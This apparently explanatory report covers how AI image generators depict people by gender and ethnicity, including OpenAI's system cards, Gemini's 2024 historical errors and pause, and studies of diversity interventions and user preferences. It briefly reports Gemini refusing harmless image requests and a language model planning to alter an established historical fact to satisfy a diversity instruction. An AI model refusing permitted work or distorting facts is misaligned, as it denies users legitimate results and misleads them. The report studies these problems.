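The second test covered only cases that OpenAI considered clear. A prompt for the directors of an American bank in 1960 would be harder, because most were white men but a picture with one exception would not be absurd. The prompt "A stereotypical Indian person" measures whether a system follows a stereotype rather than whether its images are realistic, since Indian people vary greatly in appearance. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish good systems from better ones.

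None of these prompts stated a person's race or gender outright. When a prompt does, OpenAI expects the model to follow it even if the result is historically inaccurate.

### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI has replaced the 2025 system several times. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025) announced Images 1.5 on 16 December 2025, and a search found no system card for that version. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, links to the announcement when it refers to the earlier version's safeguards. Neither that card nor the September card for Images 2.5 contains a demographic evaluation.

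Both cards instead measure how well OpenAI blocks forbidden pictures. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures with Images 2.0 in its standard mode, using prompts written to break its rules. Its grading software judged that 685 of the pictures, or 22%, broke the rules, and the safeguards caught 96% of those. For Images 2.5, OpenAI separated the results by category, including sexual content, hate and political material. A picture of a white male chief executive breaks none of these rules, so a generator that showed every executive as a white man could get a perfect score.

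In March 2025 OpenAI called entropy and the share of prompts with mixed results its key measures of progress on gender. The two later cards omit both measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made the improvements it had planned for the following months. The omission does not mean that the pictures became less varied.

OpenAI released its newest system, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its system cards, lists a card for this version that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and the marking of generated images. The index's summary of the card does not mention demographic results.

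Prompt rewriting also continues. Developers can still read the rewritten text, according to Popular AI, so they could now repeat Spennemann's comparison of prompts and pictures without tricks such as unfinished signs. The text would show whether the chat model had specified a woman, but not which hidden instruction had led it to do so.

There is little systematic evidence about how the systems of 2026 depict executives, but there are some informal tests. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026) describes an April test in which ChatGPT produced one picture for each of 11 occupations, using a new account with personalisation switched off. The chief executive was a white man in his mid-fifties, in a navy suit and a corner office. Nine of the 11 people looked white, and the other two were a line cook and a janitor. The article names the chat model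 but not the image model, which could have been Images 1.5 or 2.0.

The author then repeated the requests, telling ChatGPT to avoid stereotypes about gender, race, age and background. The chief executive and the doctor each became a middle-aged woman with short dark hair and no obvious ethnicity, and several other roles produced almost the same person. The article states that all 11 pictures showed women, but later describes the line cook as the same Asian man as before. In 10 of the 11 pairs, the person's apparent age changed by less than a decade.

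Mind the Product had only one picture per role, which is too little evidence for its broader claim that ChatGPT reserves prestige for white men. The second set does illustrate a difficulty with diversity instructions. Each request ran in a separate chat, so the system had no record of the people it had already shown. If it responds to the same instruction the same way each time, it replaces one uniform figure with another. The hidden words of 2022 avoided this problem because they varied randomly between requests.

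## Google Gemini in 2024: diversity instructions that contradicted the request

Google, like OpenAI, tried to make its pictures of people more varied. In February 2024, its Gemini chatbot did this even when users asked for historical figures whose gender and ethnicity were documented. Google stopped Gemini from generating people within weeks of launching the feature and took about six months to begin restoring it.

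### What Gemini produced

Google added image generation to Gemini, formerly called Bard, in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* describes results from later that month. A request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what looked like three women of colour and an Asian American man, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. A request for "a German soldier from 1943" produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Quartz reported that other users posted pictures of a female pope and a Black pope.

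Gemini also refused one reporter's request for Vikings and Robertson's request for "an American president from the 1800s." A former Google employee complained that requests for Swedish and American women produced almost nobody who looked white.

These are individual examples, many of which users shared because they were striking, so they don't show how often Gemini made such errors. The results also varied. Users reported mostly non-white Founding Fathers, but on 21 February Robertson got groups of almost exclusively white men.

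Google apologised that day and announced the pause on 22 February, according to AFP's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024). Five days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Pichai said Google had effectively betrayed users' trust by favouring ethnic minorities. But in the full letter, published in Albergotti's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024), Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", without saying whom the bias was against.

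### The two causes Google gave

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests that clearly should not show a range. This accounts for the images of senators and soldiers. He also wrote that Gemini had become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

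Raghavan did not say how Google had tuned the system. The Decoder suggested that Google was rewriting prompts, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. Gemini's reply to the request for a senator supports this, because it offered "diverse" senators when the user had not asked for diversity. But the reply does not prove that the image model received the word "diverse", and different training could have produced similar pictures.

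### Three kinds of request

Raghavan distinguished requests that should produce a range of people from two kinds of request that should not.

| Kind of request | Example | What determines the person's attributes | Effect of adding "from diverse racial groups" |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the attributes | "a white veterinarian with a dog" | The user's words | Contradicts the user |
| Fixes them by historical fact | The members of a named government or board in a given year | The historical record | Contradicts the record |
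| Leaves them open | "a CEO" | Nothing in the request | Favours some acceptable pictures over others |

A diversity instruction that changes an attribute the user stated makes the image less faithful to the prompt. If the user names a historical group without mentioning gender or ethnicity, an image that changes either is still wrong because it misrepresents the people in that group.

Neither objection applies to a request for "a CEO". The CEO could be a woman or a man, so no single picture can get the gender wrong. The share of women across a hundred pictures can differ from a benchmark, but the request does not specify which benchmark to use. Adding a diversity instruction and leaving it out are therefore both policy choices.

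A system can avoid the first error by checking whether the prompt already includes a gender or ethnicity. OpenAI's 2022 technique applied only to prompts that included neither. That rule would not have prevented the second error, Gemini's mistake with the senators, because "a US senator from the 1800s" includes neither. Avoiding that error requires historical knowledge, which OpenAI's later test for ahistorical pictures was meant to check.

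A request for a picture of a US senator from the 1800s determines the senator's gender but leaves some room for variation in race. No women served in the Senate that century, so a picture of a female senator is an error. A Black male senator would be rare but historically accurate, since two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, took their seats in the 1870s.

Other requests limit the mix of people across many pictures without determining who appears in any one of them. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) gives the example of street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo, which should reflect the people who live in each city. Similarly, one picture of an Asian American woman is an accurate response to a request for "an American woman", but a system that never showed a white American woman would misrepresent the country.

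### Measuring the cost to historical accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested how often a diversity instruction makes historical pictures less accurate. They built 756 test cases, each naming an event and a group that took part in it.

The researchers first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for famous events since 1700. They varied the period, the region and the majority group, and asked for three groups of participants per event. GPT-4o then wrote search queries about the participants' gender or ethnicity, and software retrieved relevant passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o used those passages to label the largest demographic group and every other group present.

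Wan and colleagues discarded labels without supporting text. They also removed participants described as "female", to test whether a generator could infer gender from history rather than read it in the prompt. After balancing the regions, they had 600 cases about ethnicity and 156 about gender. Two volunteers checked 130 of these and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers could not test Gemini because of the pause. They generated pictures with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, first from a plain prompt and then with each of two diversity instructions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" or "diverse gender groups". The other, from *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?* (Bansal, Yin and colleagues, 2022), added a condition such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender".

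Bansal and colleagues designed that wording for open-ended requests. Even for those, it could overcorrect. With it, an early version of Stable Diffusion showed more women than men as police officers. Wan and colleagues applied the wording to requests for images of people whose demographics are established by the historical record.

The FairFace classifier labelled the gender and ethnicity of each face. The main accuracy measure is the share of possible groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. FairFace has seven ethnic categories. If everyone at an event was white but the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes one group and correctly leaves out four, so it scores five out of seven, or 71%.

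The table shows the average change in DALL·E 3's pictures across the two instructions. A picture is more diverse if it includes more of the possible groups.

| Result of adding a diversity instruction | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which diversity rose | 38.6% | 54.7% |
| Share of those cases in which accuracy fell | 68.13% | 63.8% |
| Cases in which diversity rose and accuracy fell, as a share of all cases | 26.3% | 34.9% |

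The last row is the product of the two above it. For gender, 0.386 × 0.6813 ≈ 0.263, so about a quarter of all cases became more diverse and less accurate. In almost a third of the cases where gender diversity rose, accuracy did not fall. Some historical groups were mixed, and images generated from a plain prompt can leave out people who were there.

These rates apply only to requests about historical groups, and two problems make them less certain. OpenAI's programming interface was adding demographic details to some DALL·E 3 prompts in spring 2024, so the study's "plain" prompts may have contained such details. Under one instruction, the gender scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion are identical on all four of the study's measures, probably because of a copying error. If the same error affected the averages, the gender percentages could be wrong.

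### Looking up the facts first

Wan and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which they call fact-augmented intervention. The version that uses Wikipedia has four steps:

1. A language model turns the event and the group into search queries, such as which ethnic group formed the majority and whether any members of each other group took part.
2. Software searches Wikipedia and selects the most relevant passages.
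3. A language model works out the group's historical makeup from those passages and condenses it into an instruction for the image model.
4. The system attaches this instruction to the prompt, which still asks for diversity, and DALL·E 3 generates the picture.

The image model therefore receives the evidence together with the request for diversity. The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones, in which they told the language model either to think step by step or to generate information about the group without searching for it. The table gives DALL·E 3's accuracy with the instruction from Bansal and colleagues.

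| Prompt | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| With the diversity instruction | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Diversity instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 71.8% |
| Diversity instruction and the model's own knowledge | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| Diversity instruction and Wikipedia evidence | 69.5% | 79.3% |

For ethnicity, the diversity instruction lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and adding Wikipedia evidence then raised it by 13.1 points. The evidence also brought gender accuracy slightly above its original level. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable because the language model sometimes generated a correct statement that only men had taken part in an event, followed by a plan to change that fact to satisfy the diversity instruction.

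The test probably overstates the Wikipedia method's accuracy, because the method's searches worked in the same way as those that had produced the correct answers and so drew on much the same material. A product would also have to handle groups that Wikipedia barely covers. Even under these favourable conditions, about 30% of the judgments about which ethnic groups to include were wrong. The researchers tested the remedy only on DALL·E 3, because the longer prompts badly distorted Stable Diffusion's pictures.

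Retrieval cannot settle an open request in the same way. A search could return women's share of all American chief executives or their much smaller share of Fortune 500 chief executives, and someone would still have to decide which figure the pictures should match, if either.

### Google's image models since the pause

Google announced in late August 2024 that Gemini would again generate images of people, with a new model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying users would get the feature first, starting in English. 9to5Google quotes the company as crediting technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Google still did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any depictions of minors.

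Google's later documentation contains little about whom its models show by default. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) lists "representation" among the subjects that specialist teams evaluated, but gives no result. The clearest disclosure is in Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the company's video generator appeared to favour lighter skin tones when a prompt did not specify race, but does not give the size of the skew.

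Three later Google DeepMind model cards cover Gemini image models: *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026). All three advertise "historically accurate scenes", and none includes demographic results. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, also lists a card for a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, updated in October 2026.

Google has thus documented more work on factual accuracy than on open requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana 2, can use information and pictures from web searches to depict specific subjects. This resembles the remedy Wan and colleagues tested. In Google's own evaluation, reasoning and search together raised the model's score for factual infographics from 1,074 to 1,114. That result does not show whether search helps the model depict a nineteenth-century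 senator correctly.

The best evidence on open requests comes from outside Google. In Balestri's audit, software classified 93.7% of the people in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures as women and none as Black or Asian, and estimated their average age at 26.5.

These results are far from the "range of people" that Google said it wanted in 2024, although the prompts did not mention an occupation. Balestri also used Google's interface for developers, not the Gemini app, which may add its own instructions. The results therefore do not show that Google abandoned its earlier policy in the app.

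### Whose values the pictures follow

Conservative commentators accused Google of discriminating against white people and rewriting history, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. Some of the attacks were conspiratorial, and Robertson found a coded antisemitic reference in at least one. But the central complaint does not depend on a conspiracy, because Google had decided that users should see a range of people, and its system applied that decision even when it contradicted the request.

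Albergotti replies that nobody at Google set out to depict the pope as a woman, and that the company made a technical mistake while trying to reduce bias. That is a good answer for popes and soldiers but less convincing for open requests, where Google intended the variety. In his apology, Raghavan defended that aim, arguing that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity. Surveys could test whether users do want this, but Google had made the choice for them. Some critics Robertson quotes accepted the aim and objected only to its crude implementation in Gemini.

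Removing the instruction would not have made Gemini neutral. Balestri argues that a default is itself a normative statement about what a typical person looks like. Baum and Villasenor's test of DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 illustrates this. They asked for "a successful person" 20 times, and every picture showed someone who looked white, male and young, although neither the request nor the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age.

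Small changes in wording could also determine whether a diversity instruction applied. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt could include the word "diverse", and slightly under half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and the pictures showed little diversity.

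Google's critics could answer that a skew inherited from web photographs differs from one that a company adds on purpose. That difference affects who is to blame for the skew's origin, but it matters less once a company has measured the skew and releases the product anyway, as Google did with Veo 3. Google could also have disclosed its default and let users change it. That would have addressed much of the complaint about imposed values, though Google would still have had to choose the default.

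## What users think a picture of a chief executive should show

When Google defended its diversity instructions in 2024, it relied partly on a guess about what users want. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) have since tested such guesses for gender. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, they asked 719 people in the United States which mix of women and men they found appropriate in AI-generated pictures, and concluded that people want the pictures to match the mix they believe exists. That conclusion is weakest for chief executives, because most participants who judged that role wanted a smaller share of men than they believed exists.

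### Three standards of equality

Richter and colleagues sort the benchmarks used in earlier research into three standards. Their example is a request for ten pictures of chief executives:

- Under proportional equality, the pictures match the real distribution. If one chief executive in ten is a woman, one picture shows a woman.
- Under uniform equality, which is the same as parity, five pictures show women.
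- Under substantive equality, the pictures deliberately over-represent the group that is scarce in reality, as a form of affirmative action. All ten might show women.

In a set of ten pictures of chief executives, one woman would match the Fortune 500 share, and about three would match the official figure for all American chief executives. Supporters of substantive equality argue that temporarily over-representing a group could make people more aware of discrimination. Some legal scholars use the term "substantive equality" differently and warn against equating it with affirmative action.

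### How participants chose

The participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and ethnicity. They first answered 15 questions about real proportions, such as how many firefighters out of ten are men. Six questions were about the roles in the study: chief executive, firefighter, nurse, "kindergartner" (apparently meaning a kindergarten teacher), thief and terrorist. The other nine were about unrelated subjects, such as depression, to hide the study's purpose and discourage people from repeating their estimates.

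The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one role, about 120 per role. Each person saw 11 AI-generated pictures, each showing ten people in that role, with the number of women ranging from 0 to 10. Half of the participants saw the pictures in rising order of the number of women, and the rest saw them in falling order. Participants indicated which mix of women and men they considered appropriate.

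For all six roles, the average answer leaned clearly towards the gender that participants believed was in the majority. For firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves, it did not differ reliably from their estimate of the actual split. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, it lay between their estimate and an even split. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

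These averages support the conclusion that beliefs about reality matter, but individual participants' preferences followed their beliefs less closely. In a regression by Richter and colleagues that accounted for the role's majority gender and moral reputation, and for each participant's gender and attitudes, each 10-point increase in a participant's estimate of the share of men went with an increase of about 4.5 points in the share they preferred in the picture. That increase would have been 10 points if everyone had wanted the picture to match their estimate exactly, although memory errors would lower it.

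*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) also found little support for deliberate over-representation, which fewer than 5% of participants preferred.

### The chief executive group

The 120 people who judged pictures of chief executives estimated, on average, that 80% of real chief executives are men. The share of men they found appropriate was about 14 points lower, or roughly 66%. The gap was the same size among male and female respondents.

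The table compares each person's preferred picture with their own estimate. The majority gender is women for nurses and kindergarten teachers and men for the other roles. The rows do not add up to 100% because Richter and colleagues left out people who did not think the role had that majority.

| Role | Matched own estimate | Chose fewer of the majority gender | Chose more of the majority gender |
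|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 18% | 64% | 12% |
| Nurse | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 39% | 32% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Thief | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| Firefighter | 32% | 28% | 37% |

Chief executives had the lowest share of exact matches and the highest share of people who wanted to reduce the majority, at 64%. That figure consists of 43% who chose a smaller male majority than they believed exists, 16% who chose a female majority and 5% who chose equal numbers.

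Richter and colleagues count an answer as substantive equality only if the usual minority becomes the majority. Someone who believes that 20% of chief executives are women and prefers a picture with 40% wants to double women's share, but this answer is among the 43% that fit none of the three standards, the largest group for this role. The low figures for uniform and substantive equality therefore do not show that few people wanted to correct the imbalance.

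Richter and colleagues reply that some mismatches may be memory errors. Participants had given 15 estimates in steps of 10 points, so a person who wanted to match reality could easily miss by one step. Across all six roles, two-thirds of the mismatches that kept the same majority were exactly 10 points. They therefore treat the share of exact matches as a minimum for proportional equality.

This is a reasonable explanation for some of the answers, but random errors should go in both directions. If all 12% who chose more men had misremembered, and another 12% had erred the other way, about 52% of the group would still have deliberately chosen fewer men. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because people who put the share of men at 90% or 100% had little room to err upwards.

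Participants also underestimated the share of chief executives who are women, putting it at about 20% when the official figure is 31%. Their preferred share was about 34%. A company that matched users' beliefs would therefore show fewer women than one that matched the official figure or users' stated preferences. All three shares are well above those the larger audits found in generated pictures.

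Participants judged a picture of ten people together, so the experiment does not directly test the usual request, which is for a picture of one chief executive. Someone who objects to ten men in one picture might accept one man in each of ten pictures. Participants had also just answered questions about statistics, so some may have taken "appropriate" to mean "accurate". The study covers only gender and only the United States.

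Richter and colleagues add that users' preferences cannot settle which standard is ethically right. A designer may have good reasons to depart from what users want, and users might change their minds after considering the principles behind each standard. The researchers also suggest studying whether generated pictures shape users' expectations. If they do, a system that matched perceived reality would be matching beliefs it had helped create.

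Interviews show that people can expect one thing and want another. For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people to describe what they pictured for short prompts before showing them generated images. One woman imagined "a manager" as a man in business attire, but was disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". Another participant said light-skinned, feminine faces matched his idea of beauty, then preferred a more varied set when he saw it. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

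### Asking for diversity in the prompt

Users who dislike a default can try to change it by adding a diversity instruction, but *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, the pilot study of five occupations, shows that the result can be unpredictable. The study compared plain prompts, such as "A CEO in an office", with versions that asked for a single person, a realistic style, no stereotypes and diversity "across the batch", using ten pictures for each combination of role, prompt and model. Each cell in the table shows women's share with the plain prompt, then with the instruction.

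| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 90% → 71% | 30% → 29% | 70% → 60% |
| Imagen 4 | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 40% → 100% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% → 33% | 0% → 43% | 40% → 22% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% → 60% | 0% → 30% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
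| Grok-2 Image | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Across all 25 combinations, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split stayed at about 37 percentage points. For chief executives, that distance grew from 25 to 33 points, and only Stable Diffusion XL Turbo moved closer to an even split. Grok-2 Image replaced ten men with ten women.

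The instruction to show diversity had little effect where diversity would have meant adding men. Eight sets of nurses or teachers were at least 90% female with the plain prompt, and with the instruction seven of those eight contained only women. The models seem to have responded mainly by showing more women, whatever the role.

Ethnicity sometimes changed just as abruptly. Imagen 4's chief executives went from all white to 89% Asian and 11% Black. DALL·E 3's went from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white. The researchers describe DALL·E 3 as responding little overall, but the gender and ethnicity of its chief executives both changed.

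The wording may have caused part of the problem. The researchers' published code generates one picture per request, so the model can't vary the people across a batch. ChatGPT couldn't do so in Mind the Product's separate chats either.

The plain-prompt results also need careful interpretation. Women made up 56% of FLUX.1-dev's chief executives here but 3% in the test by Sufian and colleagues, a difference too large to be due to chance. The setting, wording or technical settings may explain it. OpenAI's interface may also have added demographic details to DALL·E 3's "plain" prompts.

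The researchers ran no significance tests. With ten pictures, a result of 60% women has a 95% Wilson interval of about 31% to 83%. FLUX.1-dev's fall from 56% to 33% could be due to chance, but Grok-2 Image's change from 0% to 100% is far too large for that.

### Setting the mix directly

A system can avoid the batch problem by deciding the mix before it writes the prompts. Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, built a tool that lets the user make this decision. It works in a loop:

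1. The user enters a prompt and the tool generates a set of pictures.
2. The user names an attribute, such as gender. A language model suggests labels for it, image-recognition software assigns each picture a label, and the tool shows the shares in a bar chart.
3. The user changes the shares with sliders or makes them equal with a button.
4. For each new picture, the tool randomly draws a label according to those shares and adds it to the prompt.

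The researchers illustrate this with a request for pictures of a kind doctor during a consultation. Most of the first ten pictures show older white men. The user asks for a chart of ethnicity, adds a missing group, makes the shares equal and generates a new set. The user can then do the same for gender and age.

Users can set the sliders to match any of the three equality standards. For chief executives, they could choose 31% women to match official statistics, 50% for parity or 80% to over-represent women. Small sets would still vary by chance. With a setting of 34% women and independent draws, a set of ten would contain at most one woman about 10% of the time.

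Twenty people used Varif.ai and an ordinary prompt box to produce varied pictures of doctors, birds or cars. Their sets scored 0.65 for variety with Varif.ai and 0.45 with prompts alone. The score measures all differences in content, including backgrounds, so it does not show whether the doctors became more balanced by gender. Two participants went beyond balance by reducing the labels they considered stereotypical, one of them to "compensate for the stereotypical images".

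Participants spent an average of 10.2 minutes on the task with Varif.ai and 6.3 minutes with prompts alone. Michelessa and colleagues interpret the extra time as engagement, since some people gave up on the prompt box. The extra time would be a drawback for someone who needs one picture for a slide.

The researchers also asked two language models to write varied prompts. The resulting pictures were more varied than most participants' sets, but the doctors in them were much less evenly split on the attributes that participants had most often chosen. The models had not been given those attributes as targets, so the comparison mainly shows that asking for variety in general does not replace specifying which attributes should vary.

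The charts can be wrong when the software mislabels pictures. It labelled frogs as green when most were not, and one participant suspected that the grass had caused the error. In a separate check, lower labelling accuracy made the charts less reliable but did not clearly make the pictures less varied. A user could therefore get the requested mix but see a chart that shows a different one.

### Finding variety the user did not think of

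Varif.ai helps most when users know what they want to vary. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for repeated features automatically. It generates ten pictures, then searches for the words that best match the whole set. For a prompt about an ancient artist at work, the words included "experienced", "beard" and "apostle", which revealed that the model kept showing an older bearded man. A language model then rewrites the prompt to vary those features, for example by describing a young Egyptian woman.

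POET filters the new prompts so that the pictures do not drift too far from the request. Each candidate receives a score:

score = (fit to original prompt − fit to repeated features) + λ × similarity between the two prompts

The part in brackets rewards a picture that still suits the request but avoids the repeated features. The other part rewards a new prompt that stays close in meaning to the original. The designers set λ, the weight on that similarity, to 0.1. A higher value would keep the results closer to the user's words and allow less variety.

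One version of POET also personalises later rewrites, using the user's satisfaction ratings and the pictures they like most and least. In a study of 28 people recruited on American college campuses, this version took 1.35 fewer rounds of prompting than a personalised tool without POET's search for repeated features, and satisfaction was 0.65 points higher on a seven-point scale. Without personalisation, POET raised satisfaction by 0.60 points, but its reduction of 0.86 rounds was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

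None of the four tasks involved executives, and some of the prompts explicitly asked for a range of people or experiences, so the results do not show that users would welcome the same variety after asking only for "a CEO". Han and colleagues acknowledge that automatic expansion conflicts with prompt fidelity and user control. Some participants also preferred familiar images; one thought a male superhero would appeal to more people. A tool that learns such preferences could gradually return to the default images it was meant to diversify.

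### The case against treating intention as the only aim

Most image tools aim to give users exactly what they had in mind. Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, argue that this aim is too narrow for pictures of people and politics. A user's idea may rest on an unexamined assumption, and a tool that carries it out gives the user no reason to reconsider. But a company that secretly changes the request imposes its own view on the user.

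Shaw and colleagues' alternative draws on agonistic pluralism, a theory developed by the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe argues that democracies cannot eliminate conflicts over meaning, so they should give opponents a legitimate way to challenge each other. Shaw and colleagues also doubt that anyone can neatly separate requests that allow diversity from those that do not. They point to the musical *Hamilton*, in which actors of colour play America's Founding Fathers to wide acclaim.

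The "agonistic" interface searches Wikipedia for pages related to the prompt and ranks them by controversy, measured as edits per editor. A language model uses the top 20 pages to write competing interpretations, each with a source and a reason to question the obvious picture. The user must choose one, and can edit it, before the tool generates the full images.

The researchers compared it with three other interfaces. One used the prompt unchanged, one silently added descent and gender to it, and one offered more detailed prompts to choose from. Twenty-nine students at one American university used all four to build a collage of ten pictures about a subject such as World War II or "a designer".

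With unchanged prompts, 98% of the pictures that students added were ones they had already intended to make. The figure was 95% with silent rewriting, 90% with suggested prompts and 67% with the agonistic interface. Students also more often gave diversity as a reason for adding a picture with the agonistic interface than with silent rewriting. The paper reports these shares as 48% and 28% in one passage and 45% and 24% in another.

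These results show that the interface made students reconsider their subjects, as intended, but not that it produced better pictures or that people would use it for routine work. The designers also keep some control over the outcome, because they chose Wikipedia, the measure of controversy and the instructions to the language model.

### Comparison with silent rewriting

Students felt less in control with silent rewriting than with their own unchanged prompts, and several found the diversity it produced inaccurate or inauthentic. They felt more in control with both the suggested prompts and the agonistic interface, and Shaw and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Being able to choose therefore seems to have mattered more to students' sense of control than the political content of the options.

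| Method | What the user can see | Effort for the user | Who chooses the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent rewriting | Only the finished pictures | None, unless the result is wrong | The company |
| Diversity instruction in the user's prompt | The instruction, but not how the model interprets it | One extra sentence | The user asks for variety, and the model determines the shares |
| Varif.ai | Estimated shares for each attribute | Naming attributes and moving sliders | The user |
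| POET | A wider set of pictures | Little, apart from rating pictures in the personalised version | The software, guided by the user's ratings |
| Agonistic interface | Competing interpretations with reasons and sources | Reading and choosing before the full images appear | The user, from options that the software selects |

Varif.ai works much like OpenAI's hidden technique of 2022, except that the user chooses the weights and can check the outcome.

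Automatically rewriting prompts can also reduce stereotypes but lose part of what the user asked for. Barve and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite prompts for three image generators, which cut a stereotype score for occupations by 69%. GPT-4o also scored the images, though its labels agreed with the researchers' in about 88% of the cases they checked. After rewriting, "a ceo" produced a varied group around a conference table instead of one authoritative white man. The new picture no longer showed which person was the chief executive, so a user who needed a portrait would have had to start again.

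Someone who asks once for "a CEO" and takes the first picture gets the company's default, because they never move a slider. Richter and colleagues accept that designers may choose a mix that users would not, but they ask designers to state the values behind that choice. A company could do this for a single picture by publishing the probability that the chief executive will be a woman.

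## Experiments on whether the images change people's judgments

Several experiments have tested whether pictures shape people's expectations, a question Richter and colleagues raised. Pictures can change people's guesses about who does a job, by a few percentage points for familiar jobs and much more for unfamiliar ones. The evidence that they change implicit associations or attitudes is much weaker.

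### Earlier evidence from image search

Before image generators became common, a 2015 experiment by Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender split in occupations by about 7%, according to *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later article on image search.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose four jobs that few Americans know, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (someone who works with gemstones), so participants would have few existing beliefs about who does them. For each job, the 130 participants saw a page of search results in which either 90% or 50% of the people were men. They then guessed whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They named a woman 31% of the time after the mostly male results and 58% of the time after the equal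 ones. When choosing between a male and a female applicant to hire, they chose the woman about 24 percentage points more often after the equal results.

Most of this difference came from the equal results. Participants already assumed that these workers were probably men, and the male-dominated results did not reliably change their guesses. In a follow-up with 137 people, male-dominated results did shift guesses toward men, but results in which 70% of the people were women shifted them toward women about three times as much.

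Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, studied more familiar jobs. They asked 423 people in the United States to search Google for 22 items each. One group looked for images of occupations and another for written descriptions in Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from the midpoint than those of either other group. If the scale corresponded directly to the share of men, that would be a difference of three percentage points. The difference was much larger for some jobs. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

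Guilbeault and colleagues also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The image group linked men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did, both immediately and three days later. The researchers call this result suggestive because scores on the test were less stable across their studies than the explicit ratings were. The three-day follow-up used only this test, so it does not show whether the changes in explicit ratings lasted.

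### Four studies of generated images

Two studies of generated images also measured guesses about groups of people: *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) and *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024). Sim and colleagues measured an implicit association, and Alvero and colleagues measured ratings of job applicants.

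| Study | Participants | Control condition | Main outcome | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | 100 | Abstract patterns | Choice of the likeliest financial manager | Right after the pictures |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Planned samples of 135 | No pictures | Estimated percentage of a group | Right after the pictures |
| Sim and colleagues | 1,881 in three studies | Generated pictures of objects | Implicit link between men and brilliance | Right after the pictures |
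| Alvero and colleagues | 570 | Photographs of real people | Ratings of real applicants | Between and after the pictures |

### Guesses about who does a job

Glickman and Sharot generated 100 pictures of financial managers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model. Viewers labelled 85% of the people as white men. Women made up 12% of the pictured managers, compared with about 56% of real financial managers in the United States.

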